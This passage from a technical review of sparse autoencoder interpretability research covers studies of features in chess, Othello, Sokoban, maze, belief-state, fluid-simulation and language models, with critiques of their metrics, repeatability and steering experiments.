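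The metrics have not been much help in choosing between SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a design that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. On the chess model, this design did about as well as four others with up to 150 active features, and somewhat worse with more.

SAEs can also miss most of the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a 2024 report in which Huben and colleagues found only 9 of 180 board-state features in the Othello model, OthelloGPT. Their own test concerns the rules for changing the board. They inserted illegal moves into games and measured how far the activations moved at each step:

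$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

They standardised these lengths against 2,000 legal games, then compared the four steps starting at a given move with the four before it. A move scores high if the activations change less than usual from then on. With the network's own activations, a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With the SAE's code instead, this rose to about 75% for the best of eight designs, a gated SAE. This design decides whether a feature is active separately from how large it is.

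Only some of the eight designs improved on the raw activations, and picking the best one afterwards slightly overstates the result. The measure also uses the whole code at once, so it could improve even if no feature corresponded to a rule, because an SAE changes how much each direction counts towards the distance. Cao and colleagues leave interventions to future work.

### A puzzle network with aligned channels

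In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that plays the game well. In each layer, the network keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of a ten-by-ten grid.

They fitted TopK SAEs to these channels, one square at a time, with at least 512 features. They kept SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features that looked interpretable. The features they describe come from an SAE of the last layer with eight active at a time. Some matched the locations of targets, and others matched the player's next move. But the network's individual channels matched the same variables, usually better. These are some of the F1 scores, in per cent:

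| Variable | Best single channel | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Target square | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Unsolved box or target | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 |

For the four moves, the SAE features scored 5.9% lower on average, mainly because of lower recall. The feature for moving left was correct 96% of the time when it was active, but it missed 37% of the moves to the left, while the channel missed 15%. The limit of eight active features could cause the lower recall.

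The rows for solved and unsolved targets come from a single channel, which is positive for unsolved targets and boxes and negative for solved targets. The SAE's features cannot be negative, so it used two of them for this channel, one for each sign.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained linear probes on all the channels together, and these scored about as well as single channels, so there was little superposition of these variables for an SAE to undo. This is probably because this kind of network applies its nonlinear operations to each channel separately, which gives the channel axes a special role that rotated axes would not have. When the original axes already match the variables, an SAE can at best reproduce them, and its sparsity limit can make the match worse. Single neurons or channels are therefore a useful baseline for any SAE, although many papers compare SAEs only with one another.

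The study's interventions used probes rather than SAE features, so they don't show whether the network uses the features. They do show that a probe can predict a variable well without providing reliable control over behaviour. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave each square, with an F1 of 86%. Editing the activations to change this prediction changed the box's movement accordingly in 49% of cases. Another probe predicted which box the player would push next, with an F1 of 74%, but edits based on it worked in only 5.5% of cases. The 5.5% figure may underestimate how much the network uses this variable, because the edits changed one square at a time and left contradictory information on the others.

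### Switching maze connections on and off

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited SAE features in transformers they had trained to solve mazes written as text. Each maze lists the connections between neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after each connection, followed by the start, the goal and the path. The two models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. They differ mainly in how they represent the order of the text. Stan learned a separate vector for each position, while Terry used rotary embeddings, which encode relative distance.

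Spies and colleagues fitted an SAE to the activations after each model's first layer. Putting the SAE's reconstructions back into the models barely changed the output, so the codes had kept the information the models used. Comparing mazes with and without a connection sometimes failed to identify the features for that connection, because adding one can change the solution and therefore many other features. So they trained decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each tree used the features at a semicolon to predict whether a particular connection came just before it. The features used in the tree's tests were the candidates for that connection.

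Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan had two, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. A second SAE trained on Stan gave the same result. A metric like coverage, which uses only the best single feature, would miss part of Stan's representation of each connection.

A separate analysis supported these results. In both models, attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two connected cells to the semicolon. For Stan, Spies and colleagues calculated the direction that these heads should write for each connection, without using the SAE. This direction closely matched the SAE's atoms once the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the general atom from the specific one.

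They tried to switch connections on by setting the matching feature to a high value at every semicolon, and off by setting it to zero. An edit counted as a success if the model then solved the altered maze. Switching connections on worked better than switching them off. For Stan, switching on worked in 35% of cases. Switching off never worked, because the switching-off test started with mazes that had one more connection than the mazes in Stan's training data, and Stan could not solve these even without an edit.

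Therefore, only Terry allows a fair comparison between the two kinds of edit. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Another possibility is that after someone deletes a connection's feature at the semicolon, later layers recover the connection from the original cell names, which are still in the text. In that case, failing to remove a connection would not show that the model didn't use the feature.

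The successful edits are better evidence than a high F1 score that Stan uses the features. They also showed that Stan could sometimes handle an extra connection when a feature supplied it, even though it failed when the text supplied the same number of connections. Stan failed because of how it handled longer text rather than how it used the connections.

### Probability distributions over hidden states

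A maze's connections are either present or absent. Sometimes, however, a network's inputs don't determine the state, and the network can only track how likely each possible state is. This probability distribution, called the belief state, is another variable that an SAE might recover.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers trained on text from a hidden Markov model, a process with hidden states that produce visible letters. In one setting, the process has three states, A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 or changes to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The state then produces its own letter with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2.

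Suppose the first letter is "a". If all three states were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. Before the next letter, the state may change, which gives

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

for A and 0.26 for each of the others. If the next letter is "b", we multiply these three numbers by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and rescale them to add up to 1. The new belief is $(0.32, 0.51, 0.17)$. In general, if $\eta$ is the old belief and the matrix $T^{(z)}$ holds the probability of each change of state together with the letter $z$, the new belief is

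$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(z)}}{\eta\,T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of the letter.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete uncertainty. With more states, the same construction gives a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) labelled each activation with its correct belief and fitted a linear map from activations to beliefs. The map recovered the shape that the beliefs form in the triangle, although the transformer was trained only to predict the next letter.

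The exact belief is sometimes the wrong target for scoring an SAE. In a one-layer transformer, Piotrowski and colleagues found a different shape halfway through the layer, after attention. There, the network adds up a separate correction for each earlier letter, and in this example the corrections shrink by a factor of 0.55 per step. For "ab", the sum is $(0.35, 0.53, 0.13)$, while the exact belief is $(0.32, 0.51, 0.17)$. The rest of the layer then produces something close to the correct belief. If we compared an SAE at the halfway point with the exact belief, we would count a difference that comes from the network as an SAE error.

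A belief state also fits an SAE's assumptions badly. Suppose an SAE has its decoder bias at the centre of the triangle and three atoms, each pointing to a corner. As in the earlier example with atoms 120 degrees apart, the sparsest code subtracts the smallest probability from all three, so the belief $(0.32, 0.51, 0.17)$ becomes $(0.15, 0.34, 0)$. We can work out the belief from the whole code, but no feature equals the probability of a state, and C's feature is zero even though C has a probability of 17%. As with the circle, rotating all the atoms together would still allow perfect reconstruction, and a larger SAE might cover the triangle with many features, each active in one region.

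### Searching a language model for simplices

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looks for simplices in groups of features rather than in single features. The method groups features whose directions lie close to the same low-dimensional subspace. For each group, it then fits a network that describes every activation as a mixture of a few points, the corners of a possible simplex.

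To test the method where the answer was known, Levinson trained a small transformer on five hidden processes at once. Each of its 432 tokens combined one symbol from every process, and the SAE had 256 features. With the best settings, the method found a separate group of features for each process. These groups explained between 31% and 89% of the variance in the corresponding beliefs, with an average of 61%. Individual features separated the processes less clearly. One was active near a corner of the triangle for each of three processes and near the centre of the shapes for the other two. A group could therefore recover a belief even when its individual features divided that belief into regions or mixed it with others.

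Levinson then applied the method to Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, using an existing SAE with 16,384 features. The search produced 13 candidate groups, one of which seemed to represent a mixture of first-, second- and third-person text. Nobody knows the true hidden states in Gemma, so Levinson needed another way to tell a real mixture from a set of features that merely happens to fill a triangle.

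The test predicts the probabilities of 50 next tokens from the mixture's coordinates and, separately, from the best single feature in the group. If one feature already contains all the useful information, the mixture should add nothing. Five of the 13 groups passed near the corners or in the interior of the simplex, and two of those passed in both places. Of the groups Levinson built from random features, three passed the initial search, but none passed the test.

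This difference is weak evidence because there were only three random groups. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, and 5 of the 16 groups passed, all three random groups would fail about 29% of the time.

The test is also too easy to pass, because a mixture of three points has two free coordinates and a single feature has only one. If many features tiled a triangle, each active in a small region, the two coordinates would usually predict better than any one feature. So the test can rule out a group in which one feature predicts as well as the mixture, but it can't rule out tiling by many features, and it doesn't show that the coordinates are probabilities. Comparing the mixture with the best pair of features would be fairer.

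Levinson also tested interventions by pushing the activations towards one corner and having another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The results were inconclusive, with real groups scoring between 0.12 and 0.42 and random groups between 0.15 and 0.36. The group for grammatical person scored highest and also passed the prediction test near the corners. But in the interior, where a true mixture should help most, its coordinates predicted worse than its best single feature. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says that confirming them would require language data in which the hidden state is known.

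### Features and fluid flow

Physics simulations also have a known state, but it may be far larger than that of a board game. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) examined Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that predicts fluids and similar systems. They fitted a TopK SAE with 22,528 features, 32 of them active at a time, to one middle layer. The test case was shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and form whirls.

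They needed a physical quantity to rank the features by, and chose enstrophy, which measures the total amount of rotation in the fluid:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\,dx$$

Here $\omega$ is the vorticity, or local rate of rotation. Each feature's activity was summed over the whole image and compared with the enstrophy at each time step. In the main simulation, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the enstrophy. To estimate what chance alone could produce, the enstrophy values were shuffled in time, and 99% of the resulting correlations were below 0.30. But about 10% of all features exceeded 0.30, leaving more than 2,000 candidates for one variable.

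The threshold may also be too low. Enstrophy and many features change slowly, and two slowly changing quantities can easily correlate over a short simulation even if they are unrelated. Shuffling the values in time removes this slowness, so it underestimates how often such correlations arise by chance. Comparing the features with the enstrophy of a different simulation would be a better control.

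Early in two simulations whose fluids differed in viscosity, the same features were active in similar regions. Later this agreement disappeared, and features that had followed the channels between layers often became patchy or inactive. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether the cause was Walrus, the SAE or the way they ranked the features. They conclude that correlation with a single physical quantity is not enough to identify the important features. They did not edit any features to test whether Walrus uses them.

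### Decodable but not used

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, test directly whether a network uses a physical quantity that a probe can read. Their simplest case is a small network that predicts how a pendulum will move next from its angle $\theta$ and its angular velocity $\omega$. The pendulum's energy is

$$H = \tfrac12\omega^2 - g\cos\theta$$

where $g$ is a constant for gravity. A linear probe recovered the energy from the hidden layer almost perfectly. But the network doesn't need the energy, because the angle and velocity already determine the next state.

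To test whether the network uses it anyway, Liao and Cao took two states, $s$ and $s'$, and replaced the part of the first activation that encodes energy with the corresponding part of the second:

$$h' = h(s) + \hat u\,\big(\hat u \cdot h(s') - \hat u \cdot h(s)\big)$$

Here $\hat u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The change this edit made to the network's output had a correlation of −0.01 with the difference in energy between the two states. The same edit gave a correlation of 0.97 for a new output trained on the same frozen activations to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends only on its energy.

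They found the same pattern in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that others had trained to predict how fluids move. A probe explained 92% of the variance in kinetic energy. The correlation was 0.06 for the network's own prediction and 0.85 for a new output trained to predict the energy.

The evidence for "decodable but not used" is the near-zero correlation for the original output. The new output must get the energy from the frozen activations, so an edit to the energy direction will almost inevitably affect it. This effect confirms that the edit can work, but it is not evidence about the original network.

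That correlation could also miss some kinds of use. Suppose a network did use energy to calculate speed. Adding energy would then make the pendulum go faster in whichever direction it was already moving, so the changes in predicted velocity would have opposite signs for left and right motion and could cancel out over many states. For the pendulum, Liao and Cao compare the energy edit with edits in random directions, but the reported comparison uses a slope, where the changes could cancel in the same way. Measuring the size of each change, regardless of sign, would avoid this problem.

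Redundancy is another possible reason for a weak effect. In networks trained on a target that requires energy, the correlation was 0.70 with 16 hidden units but 0.19 with 64, although a probe could read the energy equally well in both. The larger networks seem to spread the energy over more directions, so replacing one direction has less effect. To address this for the pendulum, Liao and Cao also replaced up to 16 directions at once, but the prediction of the next state still did not follow the energy.

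A network may not use a variable that a probe recovers from it, and this can affect its behavior on new data. Liao and Cao trained 12 networks on a task that the networks could solve with either the intended variable or a shortcut that worked only on the training data. A probe recovered the intended variable perfectly from all 12, so it could not show which networks relied on the shortcut. On new data, the six that relied on it were right 14% of the time, and the other six were always right. Edits distinguished the two groups before this test.

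An SAE feature can mislead in the same way as a probe. Liao and Cao fit a small SAE, but only to a network trained on a target that requires energy. The SAE's best feature had a 0.84 correlation with the energy, and deleting it disturbed the output about seven times as much as deleting a random feature. The disturbance was still small, probably because the energy was spread over many of the 58 active features. Running the same test on the network that predicts the next state would show whether an SAE also finds features for variables that the network doesn't use.

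### Whose variables are they?

When a network's state is known, researchers can check whether a feature matches a variable they have named, how many features it takes to capture the variable, and whether a single channel would match it better. They can also intervene to check whether changing the feature has the effect that changing the variable should have. But researchers still choose the variables, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics depend on such preconceptions.

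A good feature can score badly if it is tested against the wrong list of board properties. One sparse autoencoder feature from a chess model detects a knight on f3 that belongs to the player to move, whatever its colour. Suppose an Othello network similarly records whether a disc belongs to the player to move, but we score its features against the colours black and white. On a square that is always occupied, equally often by each colour, a perfect "my disc" feature would detect half the black discs, and only half of its detections would be black. Its F1 score for "black" would be 0.50, lower than the 0.67 of a useless feature that is always active.

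An SAE could also score low because the network lacks the variable. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. The model sometimes predicted a move after one sequence of moves but not after another that led to the same board, so the board position does not fully determine its predictions. A supervised probe can help distinguish this case from a failure of the SAE. If the probe finds the variable but no feature matches it, the SAE has probably missed it.

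Variables that nobody has named don't affect the score. In the maze models, most SAE features did not represent connections, and Spies and colleagues found these features more spread out and harder to interpret. The successful edits show that the connection features matter, but the model may use others too. A test would be to keep only the named features, replace the rest with their average values and see how many mazes the model can still solve.

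## Sparse autoencoders on language models reading text

Nobody can list every fact about a page of ordinary text, as a chess program can for a board. Researchers therefore have no complete list against which to check the features of an SAE trained on a language model reading such text. They can still retrain the SAE to see whether the same features return, check whether features change over the course of a text in the way its content does, and edit a feature to see whether anything changes besides the concept it seems to represent.

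### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the atoms. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%.

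A low overlap need not mean that the unshared features are wrong. The network might store far more variables than one SAE has room for, so that each run finds a different selection. But the runs are not sampling evenly from a common pool. If every run had the same 42% chance of finding any given variable, only about 1.3% of the features in one SAE would be missing from all of eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% were missing. Each dictionary seems to have a core of features that usually reappear in other runs and a large remainder that hardly ever do.

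Many of the remaining features have a clear meaning, so a good label doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the feature. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a more hopeful number. (Song also led the work on adding relations over time to an SAE.) They pair the atoms of two runs and average the absolute cosines:

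$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|d_i \cdot d'_i|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_i\rVert}$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are partners and $n$ is the number of atoms. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, the agreement was 0.80. This is an average similarity, not the share of features in common. In one comparison, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose's. The dictionaries were also half the size of theirs, and the researchers had chosen the training settings that gave the most agreement.

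Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies differ in so many other ways that the cause of this disagreement is unclear. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time.

Rare features were the least repeatable in Song and colleagues' runs. Feature pairs that were active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active pairs. Relying on a single SAE run is therefore especially risky when looking for a rare concept.

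### What agreement can and cannot establish

Two runs that both recover the true variables, up to order and scale, must have matching dictionaries, so agreement between runs is necessary if both have succeeded. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees. If two matched features have a lower cosine and are meant to represent the same variable, at least one of them is more than 22 degrees from that variable's true direction.

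An exception occurs when the SAE has more atoms than the data has true directions. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, the data came from 80 true directions and the SAE had 160 atoms. The match with the true directions was 0.95, counting only the 80 best-matching atoms, but the agreement between runs, counting all 160, was only 0.77. Each run contained nearly all the true directions, along with many other atoms that varied between runs. On a real network, where the true directions are unknown, researchers would not know which atoms to keep.

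An agreement score is also hard to interpret without knowing what random dictionaries would score. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activations, two random dictionaries of 16,384 atoms would score about 0.14, so 0.80 is far above chance. In another artificial test, with 16 atoms in eight dimensions, random dictionaries would score roughly 0.6. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true dictionary in that test, while a ReLU SAE scored 0.63, barely above chance.

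Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that the features match the variables that drive the model, because every run may merge two concepts that always occur together in the training text, as with the mug and the block.

Changing the size of the dictionary can expose some of these mergers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a large SAE into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. Some could replace a similar feature that the small SAE already had. Others improved the small SAE's performance when added, which means it had missed something.

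They also trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first, and it often split an atom into a few more general ones. For example, it split an atom for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An L1 penalty favors combining general atoms into specific ones. If three perpendicular atoms of length one are each active at a value of 1, the penalty is 3. A single atom of length one along their sum can produce the same activation with a penalty of 1.73.

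However, the split describes the geometry of the atoms and does not show that the language model computes "Einstein" from those parts. If later layers look up facts about Einstein along the combined direction, the unsplit atom may better match the variable the model uses. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, unless another method can find units that do not depend on that choice.

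### An assumption about neighbouring tokens

All of these SAEs ignore the order of tokens, as the shuffling argument showed. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as an assumption about probability. Minimising an SAE's loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a prior, which is a distribution the codes are expected to follow before anyone sees the data. Let $\mathcal R$ be the sparsity penalty and $z_t$ the code for token $t$. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product:

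$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \mathcal R(z_t)}$$

Under this prior, the codes for different tokens are independent and have the same distribution. The typical number of active features should therefore be the same at the start of a document as at the end.

Lubana and colleagues found that language models' activations, by contrast, vary in more dimensions as a text goes on. With 500 tokens of context, a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' activations explained up to 80% of an activation's variance. The weights depend on the activation being explained, so the sum does not forecast it. Some of the fit is also expected by chance, since 500 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations would explain about 22% of the variance in unrelated vectors.

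An SAE can learn good features despite a false prior, because the activations can override it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) tested this on ordinary SAEs by measuring how far the activation still pointed along a feature's atom some time after the feature had been active. In natural documents, this signal was still clearly above its usual level after 512 tokens. It disappeared much sooner in text strung together from sentences of different documents. The atoms of an ordinary SAE can therefore track lasting content even though training ignored token order.

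However, adding the previous token's features removed only 0.4% to 0.9% of the remaining reconstruction error. The current activation already seems to contain most of the context that an SAE can use.

### When nearby activations get different features

The more concrete problem is that context may use up the SAE's limited number of active features. Suppose the activations near some point can vary smoothly in $m$ independent ways, and the SAE has $K \le m$ active features. By Lubana and colleagues' support-switching proposition, if the reconstruction error is low, some neighbouring activations must have different supports (sets of active features).

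Reconstructions from a fixed set of $K$ atoms fill at most $K$ dimensions, so they cannot follow every change in the activation when $K$ is smaller than $m$. If an activation depends on the positions of both the mug and the block, it can move anywhere within a small patch of a plane. A single atom covers only a line, so the SAE has to switch atoms to follow the movement. When $K$ equals $m$, a flat surface may avoid this problem, but a curved one may not. For example, the circle that represents an angle has one dimension, but an SAE with one active feature still has to divide it into sectors.

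A smooth change in meaning could therefore look like a series of abrupt events in the code. But the proposition depends on low reconstruction error. The standard SAEs in Lubana and colleagues' tests left 14% to 20% of the squared length unexplained, and an SAE with that much error need not switch in response to a small movement. The proposition therefore does not establish that context caused any particular switch in these SAEs.

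### Separating predictable from new information

As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which describes each activation with two codes:

$$x_t \approx D\big(z_t^{\text{pred}} + z_t^{\text{new}}\big)$$

An attention layer builds the predictable code from earlier tokens, using the current activation to weight each one. A standard SAE then encodes what is left. Only this new part has to be sparse and is assumed to be independent over time.

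On web text, the method reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations as accurately as the best standard SAE, with an error of 0.139. To see what each code contained, Lubana and colleagues split the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts with equal energy. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each part with the pattern in each code, where 1 means the patterns match:

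| Code | Match with the slow part | Match with the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Across 50 stories with known event boundaries, the predictable codes of tokens from the same event were also much more similar than those of tokens from different events.

These results are partly built into the method. A weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly in almost any text, so a running average of an ordinary SAE's features would have been a fairer comparison. The predictable code accounts for about 80% of the reconstruction's vector length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance. Much of that length may come from an average activation that barely depends on context.

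A test with an artificial text provides stronger evidence. The text is a random walk on a small graph whose nodes are named with ordinary words, such as "apple" and "car". After enough steps, Gemma-2-2B predicts words that are neighbours on the graph, and the main directions of its activations form a map of the graph. The predictable code shows this map clearly. Averaging could again be responsible, because a random walk visits neighbours close together in time. But the researchers also replaced the predictable code for the last word with that of another node, and for four of the nine nodes, the model's predictions changed as expected from the graph. Edits to the other codes never had this effect.

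Even this success concerns the code as a whole. The predictable code has no sparsity limit, and in Luo and colleagues' version for Pythia-160M, an average of more than 2,600 of the 16,384 entries in the combined code were active. Rotating the code would not change the similarities between tokens, so these similarities are evidence that the method has found a state, but not that any single feature matches a variable.

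Training did not always produce the intended split. In a deep layer of Llama, the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction, which suggests that the method does not find a large predictable part everywhere. The same thing often happened in Llama when the new part used TopK. Switching to BatchTopK, which limits active features across a batch rather than for each token, prevented this. The split therefore depends on the SAE's design as well as on the activations.

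### Rewarding persistence and learning it

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a single sparse code but reward some features for lasting. They reserve 20% of about 16,000 features for high-level content, such as the topic, and leave the rest for details such as grammar. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level part of the code for token $t$ in text $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity. Besides the reconstruction error, training minimises

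$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and a matching term with the roles of the two tokens reversed. This loss is low when the code resembles that of the previous token and differs from the codes of other texts in the batch.

The high-level features changed more smoothly than those of standard SAEs, and reconstruction was almost as good. Classifiers given the code were also better at identifying a token's subject and the exam question it came from. However, the training loss rewards both smoothness and telling texts apart, and telling exam questions apart is similar to telling texts apart. Identifying the subject is a better test because training used no subject labels.

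The boundary between high-level and low-level content depended on the settings. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised accuracy at identifying the question by 11 points and lowered accuracy at identifying parts of speech by 10. Enlarging the high-level group to half the features had a similar effect. Bhalla and colleagues treat the settings as a choice for the user, but the dependence on them also suggests that the data do not determine a single boundary.

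Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found that persistence did not clearly separate the high-level group of features from the low-level group. On Pythia-160M, the high-level group was less smooth, scoring 0.18 against 0.11 for the low-level group (lower is smoother). Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group.

Persistent SAEs, which Luo and colleagues introduce, have no preset groups. Each feature $j$ has a state, $h_{j,t}$, which at every token moves part of the way from its previous value towards the feature's new activity, $a_{j,t}$:

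$$h_{j,t} = h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,\big(a_{j,t} - h_{j,t-1}\big)$$

The closer $\lambda_j$ is to 1, the more of the old state remains. The decoder takes these states as input, and training adjusts each $\lambda_j$ along with the other weights. If carrying a feature forward helps reconstruct later activations, training should increase its $\lambda_j$.

There is good evidence that these timescales come from the data. On Pythia-160M, the median $\lambda_j$ ended between 0.134 and 0.142 for all five ways of setting the starting values. The model's activations also stayed elevated for longer along the atoms of features with a higher $\lambda_j$, and this measurement does not use the state. The smoothness of the slow features, however, comes largely from the formula, since their activity before averaging was less smooth than that of standard SAEs.

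The memory is often very short. With $\lambda_j = 0.13$, only 13% of a feature's state remains after one token. A slow feature for cosmology in Gemma-2-2B had $\lambda_j = 0.918$, so its state halves about every eight tokens. Yet the slow features helped a classifier detect a malicious instruction up to 350 tokens after it appeared. At the cosmology feature's rate, almost none of the state would remain after 100 tokens. Unless the relevant features last much longer, they must become active again because the model's activations still contain the instruction. Luo and colleagues suggest that carried state and renewed activity both contribute.

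They also tested whether simple averaging would work as well. They joined exam questions on different subjects, and a classifier had to identify the current subject from Gemma-2-2B's features. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Code | Variance explained | Score with 1% of features | Score with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| The same, averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
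| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The Persistent SAE used its slowest features first, while the other two used features in random order. With all the features, plain averaging gave the best score, though it made the reconstruction very poor. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates information about the subject in a few features. Learning the timescales for an already trained SAE did not have this effect, as the slowest 1% of its features scored only about 0.55.

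Timescales could in principle also help identify individual variables, since AMUSE separates signals whose correlations over time differ. But many features have similar values of $\lambda_j$, which would make them hard to separate this way. Training two Persistent SAEs from different seeds and pairing their atoms would show whether learned timescales make the features more repeatable.

### Changing one concept at a time

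A feature can be repeatable and persist for the right length of time without giving control over one concept alone. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence was labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment and subject area. The researchers could set how strongly two labels were correlated in the 382,884 training sentences. They fitted several kinds of SAE to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between activations.

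Most features were informative about only one concept, but each concept involved many features. Adding features to a classifier kept helping much until it had at least ten. For most methods, features began to match concepts less well once the correlation between two labels exceeded 0.5.

For the intervention, Mueller and colleagues picked the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal value. Classifiers on the model's last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept. The selectivity of a feature is the size of its effect on the intended concept value divided by the total size of its effects on the values of other concepts. The table shows the average and the best feature when the labels were almost uncorrelated in training:

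| SAE | Pythia-70M, average (best) | Gemma-2-2B, average (best) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| TopK | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |

An average of 0.25 means the unwanted effects typically added up to about four times the intended one, though they were spread over several concept values. A feature that correlates with a single concept can therefore still change many others.

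The classifiers probably do not explain the result, since each one identified its own concept well on ordinary sentences and was at chance on the others. The size of the edit may be part of the problem, because values five times the normal maximum could push the activations into a range that real text never produces. The edit was also partial, since it changed only one of at least ten features that represent a concept. The result is evidence against using one feature to control a concept, but a group of features might still work.

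When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effect on the log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. They interpret this as evidence that the features act on non-overlapping subspaces, but additivity is weak evidence for that. If the output depends linearly on the positions of the mug and the block, the effects of editing along $p+q$ and along $q-p$ also add exactly, even though each edit moves both objects.

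Standard benchmarks do not fill this gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines a test that deletes the features most important to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than classifiers for related concepts. With 500 features deleted, SAEs for Gemma-2-2B scored worse the longer they trained. With 50 deleted, scores from repeated evaluations of a single SAE had a standard deviation of 23% of their average. A change in such a score is therefore weak evidence about whether the features have become more selective.

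### Text as a record of actions

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its next input, so the token is an action and the text so far is part of the state. But a corpus records only the choices its writers made. Long passages rarely occur twice with different continuations, so the data seldom show what would have followed from another choice in the same context. Recordings of a robot that always takes its preferred action have the same weakness.

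This makes persistence hard to interpret. People writing about cosmology keep using words about cosmology, so a feature for the topic may stay active because the network maintains a record of it, or because each new phrase supplies more evidence. The random walk on the graph avoids part of this problem, since each word is picked at random from the neighbours of the previous one.

The missing comparison is easy to make with a language model. A researcher can take one passage, add different next tokens and run the model on each version. A sparse shift autoencoder could then learn from the differences between the results, as it could from a world model's predictions for different actions. The researcher would need to choose the tokens carefully, because random tokens often produce nonsense, while the model's most likely next tokens may differ too little.

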